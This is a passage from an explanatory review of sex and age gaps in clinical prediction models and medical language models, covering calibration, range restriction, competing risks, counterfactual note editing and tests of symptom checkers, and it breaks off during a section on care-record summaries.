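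In *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (2022), Cao and colleagues rebuilt the main parts of the model, trained it on veterans, and tested it on veterans and on patients at a large academic hospital, where the numbers of women and men were similar. It performed worse for women in both groups. For milder kidney injury it was less well calibrated for women, and for severe injury it was worse at ranking them by risk, so checking one measure at one stage would have missed one of these problems.

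They then updated the model with data from the academic hospital. This removed most of the gap there, but women veterans still got worse predictions than men. Cao and colleagues concluded that sample size alone could not explain the gap. If it did, the update should have helped women everywhere. Six per cent of 700,000 is also more than 40,000 women, many more than most medical models are trained on. Women veterans may differ from other women in ways that the records don't capture, though the experiment could not identify those differences.

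The gaps were larger in a much smaller dataset. In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* (2022), Straw and Wu studied the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, a public collection of records from 441 men and 142 women that researchers have often used to build classifiers for liver disease. They recreated four common types of classifier and reached overall accuracies of 71% to 79%, in line with earlier publications. Nobody seems to have compared the errors by sex before. All four classifiers missed a larger share of the women with liver disease than of the men. The gap was 21 percentage points for random forests and 24 for logistic regression, the two methods that earlier papers had rated best.

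Different base rates may explain part of this gap of more than 20 points, since about 73% of the men in the dataset have liver disease, compared with 65% of the women. But that difference is modest, so the gap probably has other causes too.

The dataset also includes only 92 women with liver disease, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the gap. If a fifth of the records go into a test set, about 18 of these women are in it, and one more missed diagnosis raises the false negative rate by more than 5 percentage points. Straw and Wu repeated each experiment 100 times, which averages out variation from how the records were split, but a different 92 women might still have given a noticeably different gap. The classifiers are also much simpler than current AI systems, so the result is more useful as a warning against reporting a single accuracy figure than as evidence about the systems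 a hospital would buy today.

### Models with little or no gap

Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, found almost no difference between women and men. Their model covers 6,940 adults in a Pennsylvania-based hospital system, 41% of them women, and predicts heart disease, stroke or heart failure within three years. Nearly 30% of the patients had such an event, which is very high for people with an average age of 45. The ratio of observed to predicted events was 1.00 for both sexes.

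That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because Harris and colleagues compared the sexes on the same patients they had used to fit the model. The model is an ordinary logistic regression with sex among its inputs. Fitting such a model makes the total predicted events equal the total observed events among women, and separately among men, so the ratio would have been 1.00 even if the model were useless.

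Predicted and observed risk differed by an average of about one percentage point along the calibration curve in each sex, a result that the fitting does not guarantee. The AUROC was 0.734 in men (0.717 to 0.750) and 0.730 in men and women combined, which suggests a value of roughly 0.72 in women. With the other inputs held fixed, being female multiplied the odds of an event by only 1.07, and the interval of 0.96 to 1.20 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

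Harris and colleagues therefore dropped sex from a simplified version of the model, which performed as well overall. The checks by sex that they describe used only the full model. Checking the simplified version by sex would have been a real test, because without sex in the model, nothing would have forced the predicted and observed totals for each sex to match. A test in new patients would be better still, and the researchers ask for one before any clinic uses the tool.

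Sex may matter less here because cocaine and methamphetamine damage the heart directly and early, which could outweigh women's usual advantage in middle age. The emergency-admission model described earlier also has almost no gap between the sexes.

### No consistent loser

The ranking gaps do not favour one sex:

| Model and patients | AUROC or C-index, women | AUROC or C-index, men | Better ranked |
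|---|---|---|---|
| JoRisk, Jordan | 0.854 | 0.757 | Women, by 0.10 |
| PREVENT, China | 0.737 | 0.685 | Women, by 0.05 |
| Emergency admissions, US | 0.818 | 0.815 | Neither |
| GRACE 3.0, Switzerland | 0.87 | 0.91 | Men, by 0.04 |

Each row compares women and men within one study. The rows shouldn't be compared with each other, because it is easier to rank people by risk in a mixed population than in a ward of elderly heart patients. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. JoRisk has the largest ranking advantage for women in this table, but it also most clearly misses more women than men. With PREVENT in China, women had both better ranking and more accurate risk estimates.

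The evidence only partly supports the common explanation that models fail women because developers train them on men. That explanation fits the original GRACE score and the kidney model. But separate training on more than 100,000 women left the GRACE ranking gap unchanged, and women were a slight majority of the patients in JoRisk's data. More data on women can correct their risk estimates, as it did in GRACE 3.0, without making their outcomes as predictable as men's.

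These results don't establish a typical size for the gap, because the published studies are not a representative sample of the models in use. A large gap can justify its own article, as it did for GRACE and for the liver classifiers. A small one is more likely to be mentioned briefly near the end of a paper on another subject, where a reader searching for sex differences may miss it. That would make gaps look larger and more common than they are. However, developers have an incentive not to report gaps in their own models, and a team that never splits its results by sex will report no gap even if one exists.

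Some gaps also go unmeasured because the groups are too small. One of the Swiss datasets in the GRACE study had 462 women, two of whom died in hospital, and Wenzl and colleagues had decided beforehand not to analyse any outcome with fewer than 30 deaths. The rule was statistically sound, but it means hospitals with the fewest women contribute least to the evidence on how these scores perform for women.

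## How large are the gaps between younger and older patients?

Clinical models usually rank older patients by risk less accurately than younger ones, and this gap is often larger than the one between women and men. In a 2026 diabetes study of about 1.29 million Americans, the AUROC was 0.742 at ages 18 to 39 and 0.607 at 60 and over, compared with 0.723 for men and 0.712 for women. Part of such a gap arises even when a model has no faults, because people of similar age are hard to tell apart. Developers can address some of the other causes.

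### A diabetes model and a telephone survey

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a diabetes model on 15,685 people from a US health survey that included physical examinations. The model uses eight inputs, none of which needs a blood test: age, sex, race or ethnicity, body mass index, smoking, exercise, previous heart attack, and previous stroke. The researchers then applied it to people who answered a telephone survey between 2020 and 2022. Among respondents aged 60 and over, the model was not much better than guessing at ranking people by risk.

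The model identifies people who already have diabetes, not people who will develop it, despite the word "risk" in the title. The telephone survey relied on respondents to report a doctor's diagnosis, so people with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy. The two surveys also measured exercise so differently that 25% of people in the first counted as active and 76% in the second.

Pall and colleagues report a p-value of 0.142 for the difference between men and women, which would mean chance could easily produce it. But the confidence intervals (0.721 to 0.725 for men and 0.710 to 0.714 for women) do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, though small.

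The predicted risks were also poor. The model's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for diabetes, 0 for no diabetes), was 0.123. Lower is better, and giving every respondent the survey's base rate of 13.3% would have scored 0.133 × 0.867 = 0.115. Pall and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model before any clinic uses it. They report neither calibration nor error rates by age, so the study shows a large age gap in ranking but does not show whether predicted risks were also less accurate for older people.

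### The same pattern in other models

*Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (Kaur, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) reports an age gap of about the same size in a very different model. The model, a neural network, predicts heart failure within five years from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. On 160,312 test recordings from Stanford Hospital, the AUROC fell from 0.80 in patients up to 40 to 0.66 in those over 80. It was 0.77 for men and 0.78 for women.

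The model performed worse for young Black patients, a gap that appeared only when the researchers divided patients by age as well as race. Across all ages, the AUROC for Black patients was 0.78, similar to that for other groups. Among patients up to 40, however, it was 0.69 for Black patients (0.64 to 0.75) and between 0.80 and 0.82 for white, Hispanic and Asian patients. The gap was largest among young Black women. Kaur and colleagues suggest that two factors may have contributed. Some healthy Black women have ECG patterns that doctors would consider a sign of disease in a white patient, and most of the training data came from white patients.

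The researchers tried to close the gap by giving the model each patient's race, sex and age, by training a separate model for each racial group, and by training on equal numbers from each group. None of these changes removed it. Adding the demographic inputs narrowed the gap among young patients, but partly by making predictions worse for the other groups (levelling down). Training separate models for each age group did not help older patients. Splitting or balancing the data left less of it for training, so it is unclear from these experiments whether the methods would work with more patients.

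Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025), in *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, used proteins in spinal fluid and other measurements to predict how soon people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. The C-index was 0.830 for people up to 70 and 0.760 for older people, compared with 0.816 for women and 0.777 for men. The exact values are somewhat uncertain. Models seldom perform better in unfamiliar hospitals, but this one averaged 0.94 at hospitals that the researchers had left out of training, compared with 0.80 for all patients in ordinary cross-validation.

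More recent and flexible models can still have an age gap. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) describes a language model that combines several kinds of patient data. Its AUROC fell from 0.928 in patients under 40 to 0.868 across the older age bands, and its average calibration error rose from 0.10 in the youngest band to 0.17 in the oldest. The study found no clear difference between women and men. But *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports no decline with age, and the emergency-admission model described earlier had little decline.

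| Model | AUROC or C-index, youngest group | AUROC or C-index, oldest group | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, US survey | 0.742 (18–39) | 0.607 (60 and over) | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| Heart failure from ECG | 0.80 (up to 40) | 0.66 (over 80) | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Dementia | 0.830 (up to 70) | 0.760 (over 70) | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| Emergency admission | 0.815 (under 65) | 0.809 (65 and over) | 0.006 | 0.003 |
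| Clinical deterioration | 0.824 (18–45) | 0.832 (over 60) | −0.008 | 0.017 |

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of age, because researchers can divide age into many bands and compare the two extremes, while sex has only two recorded values. In the dementia study, which split people into two groups at age 70, the age gap is less than twice the sex gap.

### Heart scores in patients over 75

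*Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested two established scores in patients from younger to much older age groups. CHARGE-AF estimates the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke. The pooled cohort equations, which PREVENT replaced, estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. The results below come from the largest of the three datasets, which covers millions of US patients.

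| Score and age group | C-index | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| CHARGE-AF, 45–54 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| CHARGE-AF, 85–90 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pooled cohort equations, white women 40–49 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Pooled cohort equations, white women 70–79 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The calibration slope compares the predicted differences in risk between patients with the real ones, and it should be 1. A slope of 0.42 means that the real differences among patients aged 85 to 90 were less than half as large as CHARGE-AF predicted, on the logarithmic scale the score uses. A low slope does not necessarily mean that a score generally overestimates risk, although Kartoun and colleagues treat a slope below 0.7 as a sign that it does. The score can still be right on average if its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low.

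The study defined poor performance as a C-index below 0.7 and a slope outside the range from 0.7 to 1.3. By this definition, CHARGE-AF performed poorly for patients aged 75 or older, who made up 17.4% of the dataset.

The study also found large differences between women and men within some age groups. CHARGE-AF does not include sex, but it does include height and weight, which probably give men higher scores. Among patients aged 65 to 74, at a threshold of 5%, the share of women whom the score flagged was 33 percentage points lower than the share of men. Its sensitivity was 31 points lower in women, and its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged) was 33 points higher. Overall, however, CHARGE-AF ranks patients by risk more accurately among women than among men, as JoRisk does.

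These differences between women and men were largest in the middle age groups, probably because few young people of either sex reach the threshold and most very old people do. In between, a modest difference in scores can put many men above the threshold and leave many women below it. Comparing women and men of all ages together would understate the gap at 70.

### Why people of similar age are harder to rank

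Suppose that only age and smoking affect the risk of a disease, and that a model predicts each person's risk exactly. There are 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, and half of each group smoke.

| | Risk, non-smokers | Risk, smokers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 2% | 6% | 0.63 |
| Older people | 20% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Everyone together | | | 0.75 |

When the analyst tests everyone together, many pairs consist of an older person who falls ill and a younger one who does not, and the model ranks these correctly. Within one age group, the model can only use smoking to rank people. The AUROC therefore falls, even though nobody could build a more accurate model from this information. Statisticians call this "range restriction".

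In the example, the AUROC is lowest for older people because smoking multiplies their risk by only 1.5, compared with 3 for younger people. Colantonio and Bittner (2025), in *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults*, report that real risk factors such as diabetes and high blood pressure also raise cardiovascular risk by a smaller factor in older adults. A lower AUROC does not make a risk factor less useful to know about, however. Smoking adds 10 percentage points to an older person's risk in the example and only 4 to a younger person's, so an older smoker might gain more from treatment.

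Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, tested QRISK3, the heart-risk score that guidelines in England and Wales recommend, on 494,865 women aged 25 to 84. The C-index was 0.863 for all the women together but lower within every age group: 0.765 at 25 to 44, 0.708 at 45 to 64, 0.641 at 65 to 74 and 0.613 at 75 to 84. Men showed the same pattern.

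Range restriction can lower the AUROC about as much for younger people as for older people. In a Chilean study of hypertension, *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs*, the AUROC was 0.890 overall but 0.760, 0.742 and 0.746 in three successive age groups.

Studies of the same score can also disagree because the spread of their participants' ages differs. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis of a heart-disease model in which the C-index rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of participants' ages. A score will therefore tend to have a higher C-index in a study of people aged 40 to 80 than in one of people aged 65 to 75.

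But range restriction cannot explain CHARGE-AF's poor calibration. Although similar people are harder to rank, a model with accurate risks still has a calibration slope of 1 in every age group. The general test for whether a model causes a gap uses this difference between ranking and accuracy.

### Deaths from other causes

Older people often die of something else before the predicted disease can occur, which statisticians call a competing risk. Suppose 100 women aged 80 each have a 30% chance of a heart attack over the next ten years if nothing else kills them, and this risk is spread evenly over time. If 40 of them die of other causes at the five-year mark, about 6 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60 will have had a heart attack by the end of the ten years. A model that ignores the other deaths would predict 30 heart attacks instead of 24, an overestimate of a quarter.

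Many standard models make this mistake because their developers treat patients who have died as if they had moved away and still faced the same risk. Livingstone and colleagues built CRISK, an alternative to QRISK3 that accounts for deaths from other causes. A second version, CRISK-CCI, also includes a score for other serious illnesses. Both were better calibrated than QRISK3 in older people, especially CRISK-CCI. Neither was much better at ranking older people by risk. For women aged 75 to 84, the C-index was 0.613 for QRISK3, 0.614 for CRISK and 0.616 for CRISK-CCI.

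At a 10% risk threshold, 79,825 women qualified for treatment under QRISK3 and 73,029 under CRISK-CCI. The smaller group included 307 fewer of the women who later had a cardiovascular event (8,542 instead of 8,849). Women who qualified only under CRISK-CCI were younger on average (58) than those who qualified only under QRISK3 (63). The comparison somewhat favours CRISK-CCI, because researchers developed it on other patients from the same database.

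QFracture, which predicts broken bones, also overestimates risk in older people. *Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* (2022) attributes this to deaths from other causes. In *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)*, however, models for detecting bowel cancer underestimated risk most at ages 80 to 89. Lowering all older patients' scores would therefore make some models more accurate and others less accurate.

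*Stroke risk in older British men*, by Ahmed, Ambler and colleagues, found that competing risks also matter more at some treatment thresholds than at others. Competing risks may explain little of the decline that Kartoun and colleagues observed. At most 3.1% of patients died before follow-up ended in the two of their datasets that recorded deaths, yet CHARGE-AF's calibration slope fell with age in both. This evidence is only suggestive, because the share who died was surely higher among the oldest patients.

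### Too few older patients, or too little information

According to Colantonio and Bittner, most heart-risk models that current guidelines recommend were built on data that excluded very old people. The models' predictions for a 90-year-old would depend on patterns in younger people, which may not hold at that age.

Models may perform much worse for older patients in datasets that include few of them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested models on three public collections of chest X-rays. In the one where patients over 65 made up only 11.9%, specificity in that age group was 10%, meaning the models wrongly flagged about nine in ten negative cases. Performance was moderate in the other two, where that group made up 32.3% and 62.6%. But the collections may differ in other ways, and a poorly chosen threshold could also produce such a low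 specificity.

More data from older patients may not be enough to close the gap. The ECG model performed worst in the oldest patients even though its training data skewed towards older people. Colantonio and Bittner reviewed ten heart-risk models built specifically for older adults, and only one had a C-index above 0.70. Another, SENIOR, is for people aged 75 and over, and its inputs include mobility and a test of mental function. It had a C-index of 0.59 in new patients and substantially overestimated their risk.

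In one analysis of ASPREE, an aspirin trial in older adults, however, PREVENT discriminated better in the oldest participants, with a C-index of 0.793 at ages 65 to 79 and 0.854 at 80 and over. The C-index of the pooled cohort equations was also higher in the older group, at 0.799 compared with 0.740. A second analysis of the same trial, with longer follow-up, found C-indexes of only 0.62 to 0.69 for the pooled cohort equations and three other scores. Colantonio and Bittner say the favourable result needs confirmation.

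Training separate models by age has also had mixed results. It did not help the ECG model, but *Age Specific Models to Capture the Change in Risk Factor Contribution* found that separate models predicted stroke with higher AUROCs in every age group than a single model for all ages, though the values were only 0.67 to 0.72.

Missing information about other illnesses is a more promising explanation of the age gap for some models. In *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*, age and sex alone gave a C-index of about 0.80 among adults under 70 but worked much less well in older people. For adults under 70, COVID-AGE, an existing risk calculator, had a C-index at most 0.03 lower than a fuller model's. For older people in one test period, the fuller model reached 0.78 in women and 0.76 in men, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 for COVID-AGE. Range restriction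 was the same for both models, so the fuller model's extra predictors must have supplied useful information that COVID-AGE lacked.

Patients with several illnesses are also harder to rank by risk. In women, the C-index of QRISK3 fell from 0.861 among those with none of the conditions in a standard comorbidity index to 0.754 among those with the highest scores. Range restriction may again explain some of this decline, since people with many illnesses are more alike in age.

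Old age can also change the signs of illness, and ordinary ageing can be mistaken for disease. Kaur and colleagues show the ECG of a patient over 80, whose weak signals and flattened waves they describe as typical at that age. The model predicted heart failure, but the patient did not develop it. Older people with a serious infection may have no fever, so scores that rely on temperature and other vital signs are less reliable for them.

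Hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to spot patients who are getting worse. Its developers deliberately left out age, according to *One Score Fits All?*. In patients with infections, *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality* found an AUROC of 0.63 for those aged 70 and over and 0.72 for younger patients. The score missed 45% of the older patients who died. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* found that NEWS and three other scores ranked patients less accurately as age increased, especially after 90. A fifth score, REMS, improved with age and outperformed the others after 94.

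### Children and young adults

Much of the evidence on children comes from models that analyse scans and ECGs. *BenchX* (2026) tested tumour-detection models on more than 85,000 CT scans and found that sensitivity was close to zero in patients up to 40. The best models failed completely in patients under 20, although their overall results could look acceptable. Cancer is rare at that age, so the models were probably trained on few cases. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) cites earlier work in which chest X-ray models missed disease more often in patients under 20.

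The results can also depend on the condition. HospiMedica's *ECG-Based AI Detects Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Heart Failure* describes a model for detecting several heart conditions. For hearts that pump out too little blood with each beat, its AUROC was 0.97 in children and 0.92 in a separate validation group. For heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood, the AUROC was 0.64 in children and 0.73 in the validation group.

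## What gaps appear when the model reads clinical text?

Models that read clinical notes also make different errors for women and men. The gaps vary between models, and the same model can have a large gap at one hospital and none at another. The causes of these gaps are harder to trace because the words of a note reveal a patient's sex and age in many ways.

### How sex and age get into a note

A typical clinical note opens with the patient's age and sex, and its pronouns repeat the sex throughout. Minot, Cheney and colleagues compared the words in notes about women and men in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021), using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Pronouns differed most, but family words such as "husband" and "daughter" also ranked high. So did medical terms, including "hysterectomy" and "scrotal", which are sex-specific,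 and "parathyroid", a gland whose disorders are more common in women.

Deleting obviously gendered words does not reliably hide a patient's sex. Minot and colleagues trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to guess patients' sex from about 1,300 documents. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. With the full text, BERT scored 0.94. With 20 gendered words deleted, it scored −0.06 after one pass through the training data but 0.88 after ten, so it could still infer most patients' sex from the remaining words.

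Some of this information may come from how clinicians describe women and men, although the experiment could not separate that from differences in illness. If doctors attribute chest pain to anxiety more often in women than in men, for example, a model trained on their notes could underestimate a woman's risk of a heart attack without using any word for her sex.

Training on notes can also teach a model associations that are stronger than the real ones. In *Hurtful Words* (2020), Zhang, Lu and colleagues took SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III notes. They had both versions fill in the patient's gender in sentences about eight medical topics. Scores for male and female words differed significantly on two topics in the original model and on seven in the retrained one. The retrained model favoured male words for high blood pressure, which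 is about equally common in American women and men, and for mental illness, although 52% of the patients with that label in the hospital's records were women.

### Comparing errors and editing notes

Researchers test text models in two main ways. They compare a model's errors on real women and men, as with any other clinical model, or they edit only the stated sex or age in a note and check whether the output changes.

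A comparison of errors can show that a model misses more women than men. It cannot show why, because the two groups may differ in base rates, in how ill they are and in how fully clinicians document their symptoms. Editing a note removes those differences, since the same patient appears in both versions. The usual standard for this test is counterfactual fairness. With Z for the patient's sex and X for everything else in the note, it requires

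P(Ŷ_{Z←z} = y ∣ Z=z, X=x) = P(Ŷ_{Z←z′} = y ∣ Z=z, X=x) for every output y.

The model's output for a patient must have the same probability whether the note gives her actual sex, z, or the other sex, z′.

An accurate model can fail this test. PREVENT fails because changing only the sex entry changes its score, but that change is right if women and men with the same measurements have different risks. A model can also pass while serving women badly if it relies on a dismissive description of a woman's chest pain, because replacing "she" with "he" leaves both the description and the output unchanged.

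Edited notes can also describe impossible patients, such as a man who has had a hysterectomy. Some researchers therefore leave out notes about sex-specific conditions, but their results do not cover patients with those conditions.

### Errors on real patients

Zhang and colleagues also used their retrained model for 57 prediction tasks. One was predicting death in hospital. The other 56 covered 28 categories of illness, each predicted twice, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. The true positive rate (recall) differed significantly between women and men in 13 tasks, and it was higher for men in 8 of them.

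With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three significant gaps would appear by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, six gaps in recall remained. They report that 30% of these favoured men, so the direction reversed, but 30% of six is not a whole number. For one insurance group, the number of significant recall gaps also rose from 33 to 35 after the correction, although a correction should only remove gaps.

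The paper's table of base rates also seems to have the columns for women and men swapped. It lists coronary heart disease in 26% of men and 38% of women, but the overall rate of 32.7% fits only if those figures are reversed. The study is therefore good evidence that gaps existed, but weak evidence of which sex they favoured. Different base rates might explain a gap for heart disease, but the rates differed by less than 3 percentage points for most of the other conditions.

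The same study offers indirect evidence on age, because Medicare, the US public insurance programme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In 33 of the 57 tasks, recall differed significantly between Medicare patients and another insurance group, and 85% of those gaps favoured Medicare patients. But in nearly all of the 48 tasks with a significant gap in specificity, Medicare patients had more false alarms. The emergency-admission model had the same pattern in older patients, whose base rate was higher.

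BERT is now an old and very small language model, but newer systems also have gaps. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted type 2 diabetes from notes that clinicians had written before the diagnosis. They compared four systems:

- HiTGNN, a neural network that links the events in a patient's notes in order of time.
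- CLSTM, a simpler network that processes the medical concepts in each note in sequence.
- Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, which the researchers trained further for this task.
- REVEAL, in which a larger Llama model writes ten answers with explanations and a smaller one scores their credibility.

They tested the systems on 291 patients from MIMIC-IV (a newer version of the Boston database) and 712 patients from a private hospital. The table gives the rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

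| System | True positive rate, MIMIC-IV | Share flagged, MIMIC-IV | True positive rate, private hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTGNN | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| CLSTM | +20 | +4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +19 | +2 | +6 |
| REVEAL | −10 | +4 | +6 |

On MIMIC-IV, three systems detected a larger share of women with diabetes than of men with diabetes, while REVEAL detected a larger share of the men. At the private hospital, two of these gaps disappeared, and REVEAL detected a larger share of the women.

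Different base rates probably don't explain these gaps. Chaturvedi and colleagues matched each patient with diabetes to one without it on age, gender and race, so about half of each sex should have had the disease. The gap in the share of patients flagged is then the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. For CLSTM, the gaps were 4 points in the share flagged and 20 points in the true positive rate, which implies a false positive rate about 12 points lower in women. CLSTM therefore made fewer errors of both kinds for women, and changing the threshold for men could not close the gaps in both error rates.

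Chance is a more serious concern. Only 147 of the MIMIC-IV patients had diabetes, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between women and men is at least 15 points. The gaps of 19 and 20 points exceed that, but those of 10 and 12 do not.

The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B about diabetes risk while giving it only a patient's gender, race or ethnicity. It sometimes wrote that women were at lower risk than men and sometimes the reverse. Adding demographic facts to the prompts improved the language models' overall performance, but it widened the gender gap at the private hospital and narrowed it on MIMIC-IV. The researchers suspect that the models partly rely on unstable generalisations about groups instead of evidence about the patient.

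GPT-4o detected only 23% of the MIMIC-IV patients with diabetes and DeepSeek-V3 only 18%, compared with 52% for HiTGNN, a much smaller model. The researchers had not trained either of the larger models for the task and did not compare their errors by sex. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released more capable models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models a hospital could use now would perform.

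### Changing the stated sex or age

In *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021), van Aken, Herrmann and Löser changed the patient's sex, age or ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III. They tested three BERT models that differed only in their pretraining data and were then trained on the same hospital notes. The table shows the average predicted risk of death in hospital when every note described a woman and when every note described a man.

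| Model | AUROC | Average risk, as women | Average risk, as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.843 | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| CORe | 0.840 | 23.9% | 24.5% |
| BioBERT | 0.826 | 11.9% | 12.1% |

Changing the patient's sex shifted the average predicted risk by at most 0.6 points. The models differed far more from each other. Although they ranked patients about equally well, PubMedBERT's average predicted risk was nearly three times BioBERT's for the same patients, so at least one of them was badly calibrated.

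A small average change can hide larger changes for individual patients, because a rise in one patient's risk cancels a fall in another's. The predicted diagnoses also changed, sometimes in ways that made medical sense. For example, BioBERT predicted a lower probability of urinary tract disorders for men, and these disorders are more common in women for anatomical reasons.

All three models predicted fewer deaths when a note described the patient as transgender. The training data contained only seven such cases, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that those patients were young. A model that learned from them could underestimate an older transgender patient's risk of death.

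The researchers also varied each patient's stated age from 18 to 89, then changed it to "over 90". BioBERT's predicted risk of death hardly changed until the "over 90" label appeared. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90, while CORe's followed the death rates in the training data, including their random peaks and dips. The models also gave 73-year-olds a higher risk of irregular heart rhythm than 74-year-olds. They processed age as a word whose meaning came from the training notes that contained it, so they did not treat 73 and 74 as neighbouring values. A formula such as PREVENT cannot have this problem because it uses age as a number. Much larger language models have since replaced BERT for most purposes and handle numbers better, but it would still be useful to test them this way.

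In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared newer language models with 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. They took 100 descriptions of patients from cancer cases and an online medical forum, leaving out sex-specific conditions, and made versions with the gender swapped or removed. The models and students answered three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or other medical resources. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which its developer trained for medicine.

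The researchers conclude that the models were more sensitive to gender than the students were. They measured this with mutual information, which shows how well the answers to the original notes predict the answers to the edited ones. However, its value also depends on how varied the answers are. For example, a model that recommends tests for all 100 patients in both versions never changes an answer, but its mutual information would be zero because its answers don't vary. A student who recommends tests for half the patients and changes ten answers, five in each direction, would score 0.53 bits and appear more stable than the model.

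This problem probably affected the comparison. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, while the students' answers varied more. The models also ran on a setting that makes their answers vary somewhat even when the note stays the same. A better measure would be the share of answers that changed minus the share that changes when a model gets the same note twice. Gourabathina and colleagues did count changed answers when they rewrote notes as conversations or summaries, and there the students changed their answers more often than the models.

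Irrelevant instructions can affect how much weight a model gives to a patient's sex. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) gave six models 117 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Without changing the patient details, they told each model that it was a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. GPT-4.1 was right under all three instructions or wrong under all three in 97% of cases, compared with 91% for the least consistent model.

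The models were less consistent when asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer with all three instructions in 81% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 59%. Llama rated the patient's gender relevant more often when acting as a male doctor than as a female one. If the answer changes with the doctor's supposed gender, a hospital should not rely on it to determine whether the patient's sex mattered. OpenAI and Google have replaced their models in this study, so the percentages may no longer apply.

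### Symptom checkers and heart attacks

Patients also use text-based tools directly. In October 2026, Khan and Paasche-Orlow published *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, a small test of Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI. They entered identical symptoms for a man and a woman in their forties. Two of the four cases described acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, such as a heart attack. One of these had the classic chest pressure, and the other had fatigue, jaw ache, back pain, nausea and shortness of breath, a pattern more often associated with women.

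| Tool | With chest pressure, man | With chest pressure, woman | Without it, man | Without it, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel, rank of heart attack | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Docus, probability of the syndrome | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Ada, estimated chance of heart attack | 5 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 6 in 100 | 3 in 100 |

A lower estimate for the woman may be correct, because heart attacks are more common in men of that age. This can be true even when the symptoms are unusual ones that are more typical of heart attacks in women. Suppose 200 of 100,000 men and 100 of 100,000 women have a heart attack, and 20% of the men's and 30% of the women's occur without chest pressure, which makes 40 men and 30 women. If equal numbers of men and women have the same symptoms without having a heart attack, a man with those symptoms is still more likely to be having one.

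Docus's explanations are harder to defend. For the man, it wrote that the syndrome can cause such symptoms "especially in males" and gave a high probability. For the woman, it described the presentation as typical of women but gave a lower probability. These explanations contradict each other, so they can't both be the reason for the estimates. Docus also called immediate medical attention "crucial" for the man and prompt evaluation "important" for the woman.

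Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that advice to seek urgent care should depend on a person's absolute risk. By that standard, Ada's estimates of 6% and 3% might both justify an emergency visit, and Ada gave heart attack the same emergency label for both patients. But it listed heart attack third for the man and fifth for the woman, and she might not read that far.

The researchers ran each case only once, with the man always first, so they could not tell an effect of sex from ordinary variation between sessions. They call their findings a basis for further research. The tools also did not consistently disadvantage the woman. Isabel ranked heart attack higher for her than for the man when there was no chest pressure, and in a case of a blood clot in the lung, Docus placed the correct diagnosis first only for her. Running each case a hundred times in random order would be easy and far more informative.

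### Summaries of care records

A language model can also influence decisions without predicting anything, by summarising records that a social worker or another model then uses. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman took a London council's descriptions of the needs of 617 older people, whose average age was 82.5, and created a male and a female version of each description. Four models summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two models from 2019.

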